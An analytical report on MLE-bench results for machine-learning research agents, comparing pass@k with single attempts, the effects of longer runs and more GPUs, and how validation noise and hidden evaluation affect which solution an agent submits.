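*MLE-World* shows a similar split among easier competitions. Nine of its 17 Low competitions had no medals in 18 submissions each. If each submission had a 10% chance of earning a medal, all 18 would miss only 15% of the time. The runs were short and used a small model, so stronger agents could do better on the same nine.

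The pattern also appears outside machine learning. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tests models on programming contest problems and gives them a chess-style rating. The rating of one version of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, but every model in the experiment still solved 0% of the hard problems.

### Valid submissions over several attempts

Chan and colleagues report pass@k for medals but not for valid submissions or scores above the median. The single-attempt averages still put limits on the rate of valid submissions.

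At one extreme, o1-preview would have the same 82.8% chance of a valid submission on every attempt at every competition. Two attempts would then produce at least one valid submission in 97.0% of competitions, and three attempts in 99.5%. At the other extreme, o1-preview would fail every attempt at the same 13 or so competitions, and the rate would stay at 83% however often it tried.

Failures in repeated attempts at the same competition are probably due partly to the competition and partly to chance. A run that overloaded the machine's memory or disk is likely to do so again with the same data. Training sets range from three samples in the Vesuvius competition to 145 million in a Facebook competition on extracting keywords. An unusual submission format could also cause repeated failures. But a mistyped column name is closer to bad luck, and a second attempt would often avoid it.

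Repeated attempts can't do much to close the gap between the valid submission rate and the medal rate. With one attempt, the two rates are 66 percentage points apart. With eight attempts, the medal rate is 34.1% and the valid submission rate must be between 83% and 100%, so the gap is between 49 and 66 points. If formatting failures are random, repeated attempts remove them, which brings the valid submission rate close to 100% and keeps the gap at about 66 points.

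### Choosing the best attempt

An agent gets credit under pass@k if any of its k attempts wins a medal, so the grader in effect picks the best one. The grader can do this because it has the test labels, whereas a user with eight finished submissions doesn't know which of them, if any, would win.

Picking one of o1-preview's eight submissions at random would earn a medal 16.9% of the time, and always picking the best would earn one 34.1% of the time. Picking by validation score would normally give a rate between these two, depending on how well validation scores predict test results.

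OpenAI applies this distinction elsewhere in the system card. It allows 128 attempts at coding questions from its job interviews, because the questions include the tests and a candidate could run them before submitting an answer. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs and other issues in real software, it reports only pass@1, because a software engineer wouldn't know the correct tests in advance. MLE-bench also hides its test labels, so by the same reasoning pass@1 is the better guide to what a user would get. Pass@k is more useful for detecting new capabilities early, because it shows what an agent can do sometimes.

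Some users care more about whether an agent succeeds every time. *Bank-World* measures this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. In one setting, pass@8 and pass^8 ranked two models in opposite order. A Gemini model completed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts (a pass@8 of 76%), but it completed none of them all eight times (a pass^8 of 0%). Claude Opus completed only 17 tasks at least once (68%), but it completed six of them every time (24%).

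### ScienceFlow in 2026

Repeated attempts made much less difference to one of the strongest systems of 2026. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent that saves snapshots of its working files and can return to an earlier one when an approach fails. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, with 24 hours per competition, the agent made three passes through the benchmark. It won medals in 54, 53 and 51 competitions, an average of 70.2% of the benchmark. Across the three passes combined, it won medals in 54 different competitions, or 72.0%.

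| Agent | One attempt | Attempts allowed | At least one medal | If every competition were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 8.7% | 6 | 17.0% | 42% |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 16.9% | 8 | 34.1% | 77% |
| ScienceFlow | 70.2% | 3 | 72.0% | 97% |

ScienceFlow's best pass won medals in 54 competitions. The other two passes won medals in 53 and 51 of those same competitions and in no others. ScienceFlow therefore won medals in 50 or 51 competitions in all three passes, won them in three or four competitions in only one or two passes, and never won one in the remaining 21.

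| Complexity | Average per pass | At least one medal in three | Never won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80.3% | 18 of 22 (81.8%) | 4 |
| Medium | 74.6% | 29 of 38 (76.3%) | 9 |
| High | 44.4% | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 8 |

ScienceFlow's chance of success is probably close to zero in most of the 21 competitions where it failed all three attempts. Three failures alone don't prove that a competition is impossible for the agent, because with a 20% chance per attempt it would still fail three times in a row about half of the time. But it would succeed once or twice almost as often. If many of the 21 were like this, there should be a similar number of competitions with mixed results, and there are only three or four.

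This consistency means that a user loses little by running ScienceFlow only once. Choosing perfectly among three of its runs would gain less than two percentage points over taking any one of them, whereas choosing perfectly among o1-preview's eight would gain 17. Rerunning the same agent is therefore a poor way for ScienceFlow's developers to win more medals. They would have to change the agent or the resources it gets.

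ScienceFlow tries many solutions within each run and keeps the promising ones, so a single run already contains much of the repetition that o1-preview got from separate attempts. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that trial and error has stopped being useful.

### Second attempts with lessons from other competitions

An agent can also change between attempts. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) tested one that builds a library of skills as it works through competitions. The agent won medals in nine of the 22 Low competitions on its first attempt. It later retried the other 13 with a larger library and won medals in eight, which raised its medal rate from 40.9% to 77.3%.

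The skills may explain only part of the improvement, because the comparison doesn't show how many of the 13 the agent would have won on a second attempt with its old library. The agent also repeated only the competitions it had failed, so it kept any lucky wins from the first attempt and got a second chance at unlucky failures. The 77.3% is therefore closer to a best-of-two score than to an ordinary medal rate.

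The five competitions that it failed twice involve identifying dog breeds, classifying leaves, predicting New York taxi fares, checking the position of catheters on X-rays, and making predictions from a table of data released for a practice competition in May 2022. ScienceFlow won the leaf competition but never won the other four, which were its only failures in the Low split. If its four failures had fallen at random among the 22 competitions, the chance of all four being among these five would have been less than one in a thousand. Two agents with different designs failed the same four competitions, so the cause is probably largely the competitions and their medal thresholds.

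A flaw in the benchmark may explain at least one of ScienceFlow's other failures. In the competition on magnetic interactions between atoms, *ScienceFlow* reports an average score of 0.68, where lower is better and the median human team scored −0.95. The prepared data for this competition lacked the structures of the test molecules, a problem for which jvpoulos wrote a repair in 2025. *ScienceFlow* mentions using a corrected setup for only one competition, on speech recognition, so its agent probably had to predict the interactions without those structures. If so, more attempts would have been very unlikely to help.

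## Longer runs and more hardware

Developers can also give an agent a more powerful machine or more time for a single attempt. A longer run lets the agent build on what it has already tried, whereas a second attempt starts from scratch.

### GPT-4o with 100 hours

In 2024, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per competition instead of 24. They also raised the limit on programs in AIDE's search tree from 500 to 5,000. Every hour, they saved and graded the submission that AIDE ranked highest.

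The agent won medals in 11.8% of competitions when given 100 hours, compared with 8.7% when given 24. Four times the runtime added about two medals per pass through the benchmark. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and slowly added others after that. The number of medals sometimes fell from one hour to the next because AIDE chooses its best program imperfectly and had replaced a medal-winning program with one that didn't earn a medal.

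The same agent won at least one medal in 17.0% of competitions over six separate attempts, or 144 hours in total. This doesn't show that separate attempts are a better use of the time than one long run, because the 17.0% counts the best of the six submissions, whereas AIDE had to choose which solution to submit in the 100-hour runs.

### GPT-4o with no GPU, one GPU and two

Chan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in AIDE on different hardware. It won medals in 9.1 ± 1.0% of runs without a GPU, 8.7 ± 0.5% with the standard single GPU, and 10.2 ± 2.0% with two. Each of these differences is smaller than its standard error. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

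More surprisingly, the agent did just as well with no GPU. The machine still had 36 virtual CPUs, which can train small models within a day. GPT-4o's medals probably came mostly from competitions where small models were good enough.

The strongest agents of 2026 depend on GPUs much more. *ScienceFlow* lists the hardware its agent used in each competition. Of the 54 competitions where the agent won a medal, it used no GPU in four, one GPU in 44 and two GPUs in six.

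### Pro² Agent with 24 and 48 hours

*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison. The agent keeps a list of the problems that seem to limit its score, with possible solutions to each and a level of confidence in them. It then runs experiments to test the solutions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash writes and reviews the code, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro supervises.

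The researchers ran the agent on all 75 competitions with one A100 GPU, once with 24 hours per competition and once with 48. The table gives the percentages they report and the number of competitions these represent:

| Level | 24 hours | 48 hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | 100% (75) | 100% (75) | 0 |
| Above median | 84.0% (63) | 84.0% (63) | 0 |
| Bronze | 25.3% (19) | 29.3% (22) | +3 |
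| Silver | 21.3% (16) | 21.3% (16) | 0 |
| Gold | 24.0% (18) | 25.3% (19) | +1 |
| Any medal | 70.7% (53) | 76.0% (57) | +4 |

The valid rate was already at its maximum. The above-median rate could have risen but stayed the same, with 12 valid submissions failing to beat the median in each pass. The number that beat the median without winning a medal fell from ten to six, so the share of above-median submissions that won medals rose from 84% to 90%.

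The extra time therefore raised some submissions above the bronze threshold. It may also have improved some existing medals. For example, the agent could have won four new bronzes while one old bronze became a silver and one old silver became a gold, which would match the changes in the table.

A difference of four competitions is small when there is only one pass at each time budget. ScienceFlow's three passes under the same conditions differed by up to three medals. If Pro² Agent's results vary about as much, two passes with equal time would differ by four or more medals roughly one time in ten. The extra day probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

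Chen and colleagues take the increase as a sign that their agent's gains are not saturating, but the medal count was rising much more slowly than before. The first 24 hours used up to 1,800 GPU-hours and produced 53 medals, or about 34 GPU-hours per medal. The next 24 hours used as much again and added four medals, or 450 GPU-hours per medal. If more time never lifts the remaining 12 submissions above the median, the agent can win medals in at most 63 competitions, or 84%.

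### How medals accumulate in other agents

PiEvolve, an agent from Fractal AI Research, gained more from an earlier doubling, from 12 to 24 hours. In the leaderboard results that *ScienceFlow* reproduces, it won medals in 52.0 ± 0.8% of competitions with 12 hours and 61.3 ± 0.8% with 24. It won seven more medals per pass through the benchmark, five of them in the Medium competitions. Both percentages count missing runs as failures, so the true gain could be somewhat larger or smaller.

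ScienceFlow's own medals also came more slowly as the day went on. According to the logs, its agent had a medal-winning result in 35 competitions within four hours and in 54 by the end. These totals count a competition if any of the three runs won a medal there. *ScienceFlow* also gives the average time to the first medal in each competition:

| Average time to first medal | Low | Medium | High | All |
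|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 9 | 11 | 3 | 23 |
| 4 to 12 hours | 3 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Never | 4 | 9 | 8 | 21 |

The first two rows add up to 33 competitions instead of 35, presumably because an average can be over four hours even if the fastest run took less.

As with PiEvolve, time mattered most in the Medium competitions, where 17 of the 29 first medals took more than four hours. In the High competitions, the agent mostly won a medal quickly or not at all. Four of the Medium medals took more than 22 hours on average. The agent would have lost most of these with a slightly shorter limit, and might well have won a few more with a longer one.

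In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times on each of 30 competitions, 20 of them Medium. Each run lasted 72 hours, and they measured the agent's results at several points during it. The agent had eight H200 GPUs, each far more powerful than the benchmark's standard A10.

Their main measure is percentile rank, the share of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats. It can show progress that doesn't cross a medal threshold. The version of the agent that used Gemini 3.1 Pro had these results:

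| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile rank | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Any medal | 54.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Silver or gold | 47.8% | 65.6% | 73.3% |
| Gold | 28.9% | 41.1% | 52.2% |

The mean percentile rank rose by almost ten points between 3 and 24 hours, but by only 1.6 points between 24 and 72 hours. In that later period, the number of runs with a medal rose by only four out of 90, while the number with a gold rose by ten. A run that moves from the 95th percentile to the 99th barely changes the average but can go from a bronze to a gold.

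The average also combines two very different groups of competitions. In six of the 30, the agent's mean rank was below the median at 24 hours and still below it at 72 hours, having changed by less than two points in each. In most of the other 24, its mean rank improved or was already at or near the top. In a competition on outlining organs in medical scans, for example, it rose from 88 to 94.

This fits Pro² Agent's results, where a second day added medals but no above-median submissions. In the extra days, both agents improved submissions that were already good but hardly improved poor ones. AIRA2 did improve weaker submissions during the first day. Between 3 and 24 hours, its mean rank rose from 49 to 96 in a competition on answering questions from Wikipedia articles, and from 16 to 86 in one on reading chemical structures from images.

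### What agents do with the time

Some models need more training than an agent first gives them. In an AIRA2 run on the competition to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, the agent trained a neural network to predict a second chemical property as well as the interactions, and its score got worse. The agent saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the network was still improving. It concluded that the idea was sound but the training was too short. It then trained a larger network for much longer and earned a bronze-level score. After adopting a better data preparation method from another of its solutions, it reached silver and eventually gold.

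The network in that run takes atom positions as input, so its agent must have had the molecular structures that ScienceFlow's agent probably lacked.

A longer run also lets an agent test more ideas. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time can evaluate only about 1 to 20 solutions a day when training is slow. If each training run took the full nine hours they allow, an agent with one GPU could finish two in a day and eight in three days.

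Several rounds may be necessary because fixing one problem exposes the next. Chen and colleagues give an example from a competition to convert 2.4 million drawings of molecules into text formulas. Pro² Agent's first hypothesis was that shrinking the drawings destroyed details of the chemical bonds, so it cropped the white margins and used larger images. This reduced the validation error from over 15 to 4.61. Most of the remaining errors seemed to come from chemically invalid formulas, so the agent restricted the model to valid ones, which reduced the validation error to 1.73. The submission had a test error of 1.89, low enough for a bronze medal.

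If that run had ended after the first improvement, it would probably have produced a valid submission without a medal. ScienceFlow's submissions in the same competition had an average error of 4.85, and none won a medal.

Finally, an agent with time left can combine several models. Averaging their predictions often gives a better score than any single model because some of their errors cancel out. But the agent has to train all the models first, so these gains tend to come late.

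In a competition on telling icebergs from ships in satellite radar images, ScienceFlow took 23.4 hours on average to win its first medal. In one run that *ScienceFlow* traces, the agent reached a validation loss of about 0.10 by combining neural networks, and training more networks didn't improve it. The agent then went back to an earlier saved state and trained decision trees on the features its networks had extracted from the images. It later combined material from two sets of networks in this way, which reduced the loss to 0.06. Because it had saved the networks, it didn't need to train them again.

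Pro² Agent reserves the last phase of a run for tuning and combining models. A separate reviewing agent rejects any change to the model's design, the learning algorithm or the form of the data. Pro² Agent may still adjust settings such as the learning rate and the weight of each model in a combination. It scores each version by the improvement in validation score minus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the version's running time, which discourages slow changes with tiny benefits. This phase may help explain why 48 hours brought more medals but not more above-median submissions, since tuning can slightly improve a sound approach but can't replace a bad one.

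### More GPUs

Extra GPUs let an agent run several experiments at once, provided that the scaffold makes use of them. AIRA2 assigns a separate worker to each GPU. Whenever a worker is free, the scaffold gives it one or two solutions from a shared collection to improve or combine. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the agent had these results:

| GPUs | Percentile rank, 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Any medal, 24 hours | 72 hours |
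|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% | 62.2% |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% | 61.1% |

Agents did much better with four GPUs than with one. Adding four more made little difference after the first few hours, and the gaps at 24 and 72 hours are well within the standard errors.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the mean percentile rank P with N GPUs after t hours:

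P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, the formula predicts a rank of 59.6 for eight GPUs after 3 hours, 73.8 after 24 and 78.0 after 72, which is close to the measured values. Each additional hour or GPU adds less than the one before. The formula can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed budget. For 24 GPU-hours, it predicts a better rank for four GPUs running for six hours (61.0) than for one GPU running for 24 hours (57.4) or eight running for three (59.6).

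The researchers chose a formula in which the rank approaches 100 as time or hardware increases without limit. The six competitions where three days brought almost no progress are a reason to doubt this assumption. The formula describes the average over the range they tested.

These gains depend on sharing results. In another test, eight workers started every solution from scratch and learned nothing from one another. Their progress levelled off after about nine hours, and their mean rank at 72 hours was 65.2, compared with 76.0 for eight workers that shared their results. A single GPU with a shared collection of solutions reached 63.5, so the eight isolated workers were faster than the single GPU but ended up with only slightly better solutions.

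*ScienceFlow* estimates that its agent would win medals in 63.6% of competitions with one GPU, compared with 70.2% with up to two. The estimate comes from the records of the original runs and matches the figure left after discarding every medal won with two GPUs. It is probably too low, because the agent might have won some of those medals with one GPU. But in each of the six competitions where it won them, the first medal took almost eight hours or more on average, so the agent could easily have missed the deadline on a slower machine.

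Better scheduling might achieve some of what a second GPU does. Across the samples in ScienceFlow's logs, average GPU utilisation was only 27.5%.

### When more time stops helping

Some competitions seem to need a different approach more than a longer run. AIRA2's mean rank for predicting New York taxi fares was 37 after one day and 39 after three. For predicting the decline of patients with a lung disease, it stayed at 12. ScienceFlow won medals within 24 hours in two of the six competitions where AIRA2 was stuck, the lung disease one and one on recommending clothes to H&M's customers. AIRA2 may have scored lower because it sets aside a fifth of the labelled data for validation, but whatever the cause, running for two more days didn't fix it.

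The scaffold also affects how long a run remains productive. *ScienceFlow* tested this on the 22 Low competitions by removing parts of its agent. The full agent won medals in 77.3% of the competitions after 12 hours and 80.3% after 24. Without the mechanism for returning to earlier saved states, the rate was 66.7% after 12 hours and no higher after 24. Without the controller that allocates GPUs and stops unpromising jobs, it was 69.7% at both times.

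AIRA2 stalled similarly when its workers split the data themselves and computed their own validation scores. Its medal rate rose only from 46.5% after 24 hours to 47.5% after 72, because lucky or faulty scores misled the search.

A time limit on single experiments can also hold an agent back, even when plenty of total time remains. Chen and colleagues give an example from a competition on detecting breast cancer in mammograms. The signs of cancer can cover less than 0.1% of an image, so shrinking the images can erase them. Pro² Agent switched to larger images and a training method suited to rare cases, which raised its validation score from 0.26 to 0.35. It then tried a larger network with twice as much training, but training became unstable and the score fell to 0.04.

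The agent tried a plausible remedy, training more slowly and averaging the network's weights over time. This made the experiment exceed its four-hour limit, so the agent kept the smaller network. A longer run would have allowed more four-hour experiments, but this experiment needed a higher limit or a faster machine.

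## Choosing which solution to submit

By the end of a long run, an agent may have dozens of working programs, but it can submit the predictions of only one. If it passes over a program that would have won a medal and submits one that doesn't, the benchmark records a valid submission without a medal, just as if the agent had never built anything good enough. AIDE sometimes lost medals this way in its 100-hour runs with GPT-4o.

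### Why the best validation score is usually too high

AIDE submits the program with the best validation score in its search tree, and many later agents do much the same. A language model usually writes the validation code as part of each program. A common method is five-fold cross-validation, in which the program divides the labelled data into five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the scores on the left-out parts. The program prints the score, and a language model extracts it from the output.

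The validation score is only an estimate of the test score. If a program labels about 90% of images correctly and the agent tests it on 900 validation images, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point from chance alone, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900) = 0.01.

Suppose the bronze cutoff is 90.0%, and program A would score 90.3% on the test set and program B 89.7%. Only A would win a medal. If the agent measures each program on its own random set of 900 images, the difference between the two validation scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, more than twice the true difference of 0.6. B scores higher in validation 34% of the time, and the agent then submits B and misses the medal.

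Having more programs to choose from can make this worse. Suppose the agent has built A and nine programs that are each as good as B. A now has the best validation score only 22% of the time. The winning validation score averages about 91.3%, which looks well above the medal cutoff, but none of the ten programs would score above 90.3% on the test set. An agent that picks the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck. The top score among ten equally good programs is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high, and among 100 it is 2.5 too high.

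These figures assume that the errors in the scores are independent. If the agent measures A and B on the same images, some of the error cancels out, because an unusually easy set of images raises both scores. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, B outscores A only 17% of the time. Using the same validation set for every program therefore makes the comparison more reliable, even if the set is no larger.

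Bugs, as well as chance, can make validation scores misleading. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe bugs that gave a program a perfect validation score no matter how the agent split the data. An agent that trusts such a score will keep building on the faulty program, and no later program can score higher. Agents also sometimes misread the score in a program's output.

### How many medals AIRA-dojo's agents lost

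In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how many medals agents lose when they choose which solution to submit. They built AIRA-dojo, a framework that separates an agent into a search policy, which decides which program to work on next, and a set of operators, the prompted steps in which the model drafts, repairs or improves a program.

They rewrote AIDE's operators to prompt the model for simple ideas first and more complex ones later, show it only the most relevant earlier attempts, and encourage longer reasoning. They then combined the new operators with three search policies. The greedy policy, which AIDE also uses, improves the program with the best score. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes returns to less promising programs in case they lead to better ones. The evolutionary policy keeps a group of programs, improves or combines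 them, and replaces the weakest.

The main tests covered the 22 Low competitions, with 24 hours and one H200 GPU for each run. The selection experiment used DeepSeek R1, with 20 runs per competition for each agent. The agents were instructed to use five-fold cross-validation, and each submitted the program with the highest validation score.

Toledo and colleagues compared this standard arrangement with two that used test scores, which a real agent could not see. In one, the agent searched with validation scores as usual, but the researchers chose the final program by its test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, according to the detailed results; the paper's introduction and conclusion give the range as 9 to 13. In the other arrangement, test scores guided the search as well as the final choice:

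| Agent | Standard medal rate | Gain from test scores in both search and choice |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE's operators, greedy | 39.8% | 16.6 points |
| New operators, greedy | 45.5% | 15.0 points |
| New operators, tree search | 47% | 9.4 points |
| New operators, evolutionary | above 39.8% | 12.4 points |

Using test scores only to choose the final program produced the whole gain for tree search and the evolutionary policy, and more than 60% of it for the two greedy agents. Validation scores were therefore usually good enough to guide the search to a medal-winning program, but often not to identify it at the end.

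The winning program was often near the top of the list. When the researchers took the three programs with the highest validation scores and counted the best of them, the medal rate rose by about 10 points. We would expect this from the example with A and B, since small errors mostly change the order of nearly equal programs.

No practical selection rule could recover all of these medals, because a program chosen for having the best test score also benefits from luck on the test set. The gains of 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what choosing better among the same programs could achieve.

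The gap between validation and test scores grew as the runs went on. Toledo and colleagues tracked the medal rate agents would have had if their validation scores had counted as test scores. For AIDE, this apparent rate kept rising through the 24 hours, while the real one levelled off and fell slightly. When they extended the runs to 90 hours, with ten runs per competition, the tree-search agent began to lose medals after about 50 hours. The greedy agent with the new operators reached a medal rate of about 53% and then declined too. The researchers called this overfitting, meaning the agents had adapted their programs to quirks of the validation data.

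### AIRA2's fixed and hidden evaluation

Much of the same group, working at Meta, later questioned that explanation. They designed AIRA2, the agent that kept improving for 72 hours in the tests of longer runs, with an evaluation procedure that the agent's model doesn't control:

1. Before the search begins, the scaffold splits the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. It uses the same split in every run.
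2. The model sees the labels only for the training part. When it finishes a program, the scaffold runs it in a separate container and scores its predictions on the search part. The model learns the score but never sees the labels.
3. The scaffold uses these scores to decide which programs to improve or combine.
4. At the end, it submits the program with the best score on the last 10%, which has played no role in the search.

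This costs the agent some training data, since it doesn't retrain the final program on the 20% it set aside.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the procedure by removing it. In the comparison version, the model chose its own validation splits and reported its own scores, as in AIDE. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs on the same 30 competitions:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
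|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank, fixed and hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank, self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Any medal, fixed and hidden evaluation | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Any medal, self-reported scores | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Gold, fixed and hidden evaluation | 20.0% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Gold, self-reported scores | 12.9% | 30.7% | 32.7% |

The procedure raised the mean percentile rank by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, both well outside the standard errors. (The text of the paper gives slightly smaller gains, 13.0 and 18.4.) The medal rate rose by 11.3 and 13.6 points, but these gains are less certain because each is slightly under two standard errors.

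After 24 hours, the two versions had almost the same share of golds, and most of the difference in medals came from silver and bronze. A poor choice among its programs can drop an agent below a medal cutoff if it is near one, but not if it is far ahead of the human teams.

Even with the new procedure, choosing the solution with the best test score would have improved the mean percentile rank by about four points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72 hours.

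Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than overfitting, caused the decline in earlier long runs. They compared choosing the final program by its score on each of two sets of hidden labels. If AIRA2 had been overfitting to the search part of the data, programs chosen by their score on that part should have done worse on the test as the run went on. Instead, their test results kept improving, and choosing by the untouched 10% was only marginally better.

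This is good evidence that AIRA2 hardly overfitted within 72 hours, but weaker evidence about why the earlier agents declined, because the new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and took the scoring away from the model all at once. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the benefit came from less noise and how much from preventing the model from tuning its programs to labels it could see. We also can't tell how much came from a better-guided search and how much from a better final choice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues isolated only one part, keeping separate data for the final choice, and it made little difference.

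The decline was also small in their own replication. With self-reported scores, the mean percentile rank fell by half a point between 24 and 72 hours, much less than its standard error of about four points. The evidence that the agent stopped improving is stronger than the evidence that it got worse.

### Whether research agents overfit their validation data

Experiments outside MLE-bench support the view that agents overfit less than one might fear. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, including image classification, language modelling and census data. One agent developed a model over many attempts, seeing only a validation score for each. A second agent summarised the successful strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third rebuilt the model using only that prompt and the training data.

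A prompt this short can describe choices like the type of network and the learning method, but not many quirks of the validation data. If the first agent's progress had come from those quirks, the rebuilt model should have been much worse than the original, but with a 32-token prompt it largely matched it.

In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far. It did at least as well with this single bit of feedback as with full scores. The restriction also allows a mathematical limit on overfitting. For a classification task, the true accuracy of the selected model differs from its validation accuracy by at most

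ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

except with probability δ. Here n is the number of validation examples and N is the number of different feedback histories that could have led to the model. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, the first model has only one possible history, and ε is 2.4 percentage points. The seventh improvement has about 14 million possible histories, but because the formula takes a logarithm, ε rises only to 4.7 points. (These values divide a total failure probability of 5% equally among seven improvements.)

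Bertran and colleagues made the agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. This supports AIRA2's practice of hiding the labels, though ordinary MLE-bench agents are somewhere between the two conditions, because they can read all the labelled data but aren't told to exploit it.

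MLE-bench agents may still choose badly despite the low rate of overfitting in these experiments. The experiments used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, whereas MLE-bench's kidney competition gives an agent five labelled samples for training and validation together. Where the medal cutoffs are as close together as in the toxic comments competition, an error of 0.001 can lose an agent a medal even without serious overfitting.

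### Losses from the final choice in 2026

Toledo and colleagues used models from early 2025, and *MARS* (2026) reports that AIRA-dojo wins more medals with newer ones. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) give more recent figures in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They compared five agents on 30 competitions with 24 hours and one A100 GPU. For each run, they graded both the agent's preferred submission and the best one it had produced.

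One of the five, Malena, is their own. It gives the model a single long session with a few tools for running code and recording submissions. The others have more elaborate scaffolds:

| Agent | GLM 5.2: agent's choice | GLM 5.2: best submission | Kimi K3: agent's choice | Kimi K3: best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 62.5% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Arbor | 45.8% | 47.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
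| AiScientist | 47.1% | 49.9% | 52.2% | 53.3% |
| MLEvolve | 39.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| ScienceFlow | 24.4% | 40.0% | not tested | not tested |

Across all the models tested, the loss from choosing the wrong solution to submit ranged from 0 to 15.6 points. With GLM 5.2, MLEvolve and AiScientist each produced a medal-winning solution in about 50% of runs, but AiScientist lost three points by its choice of submission, while MLEvolve lost eleven.

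MLEvolve searches a tree of separate programs and submits the one with the best self-reported score, without rechecking the leading candidates at the end. AiScientist requires its model to compare candidates before submitting. In the decisions it recorded, the model cited how it had validated each candidate and explained its preference.

A small loss can also mean that an agent had little to choose from, since an agent with only one submission would lose nothing. This measure is therefore most useful for comparing agents whose best submissions are about equally good.

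ScienceFlow's medal rates here are also far below the 70.2% in its own evaluation. Even with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a close relative of the model used there, it won medals in 34.4% of runs. The original evaluation covered all 75 competitions and allowed up to two GPUs, which may explain part of the difference. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed several faults in the rival scaffolds and tried other settings for them, but they may still have tuned their own agent better.

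A more controlled comparison used GLM 5.2 and the same basic software for both approaches. In one, the model made several independent attempts within 24 hours, and the scaffold submitted the one with the best validation score. In the other, Malena spent the 24 hours in a single session. The best submissions each approach produced were nearly equal, with mean percentile ranks of 71.0 for the independent attempts and 71.2 for Malena. The submissions each approach chose had mean ranks of 64.2 for the independent attempts and 69.3 for Malena.

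Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that Malena chooses better because it uses the same validation code and data split throughout a session. Independent attempts each design their own validation, so their scores aren't directly comparable. To investigate, they tried three changes to the independent attempts, this time with a total of 12 hours:

| Arrangement | Rank of chosen submission | Rank of best submission | Gap |
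|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation rules in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A fixed validation set with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| A simple shared solution as the starting point | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared starting point, which included a validation method, reduced the gap between the best and chosen submissions the most, but only because the best ones got worse while the chosen ones didn't improve. The hidden validation set should also have made the scores comparable, yet it reduced the gap by less than a point. That counts somewhat against the explanation, although the confidence intervals overlap.

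The effect is also much smaller than the one AIRA2 got from its own hidden data. This is most likely because AIRA2 used its scores to guide a long search, whereas these attempts were independent and the scores affected only the final choice. The model and time limit also differed.

Running several sessions at once made it harder to choose the best submission. On 14 difficult competitions, a single Malena session won medals in 55.7% of runs. Three sessions sharing one machine won medals in 52.4% of runs, but would have done so in 60.7% if their best submissions had been chosen. When the three sessions could also send each other messages, they won medals in 33.3% of runs, but would have done so in 53.0% with their best submissions.

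### How much of the gap a better choice could close

These experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between valid submissions and medals comes from the final choice. The table assumes that every run ended with a valid submission, so the gap is 100% minus the medal rate:

| Agent and model | Medal rate | Gain from a perfect choice | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve, Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 13.3 points | 27% |
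| ScienceFlow, GLM 5.2 | 24.4% | 15.6 points | 21% |
| AIRA-dojo tree search, DeepSeek R1 | 47% | about 9 points | 18% |
| MLEvolve, GLM 5.2 | 39.2% | 10.8 points | 18% |
| Malena, Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 5.6 points | 14% |
| Malena, GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 2.5 points | 7% |
| AiScientist, GLM 5.2 | 47.1% | 2.8 points | 5% |

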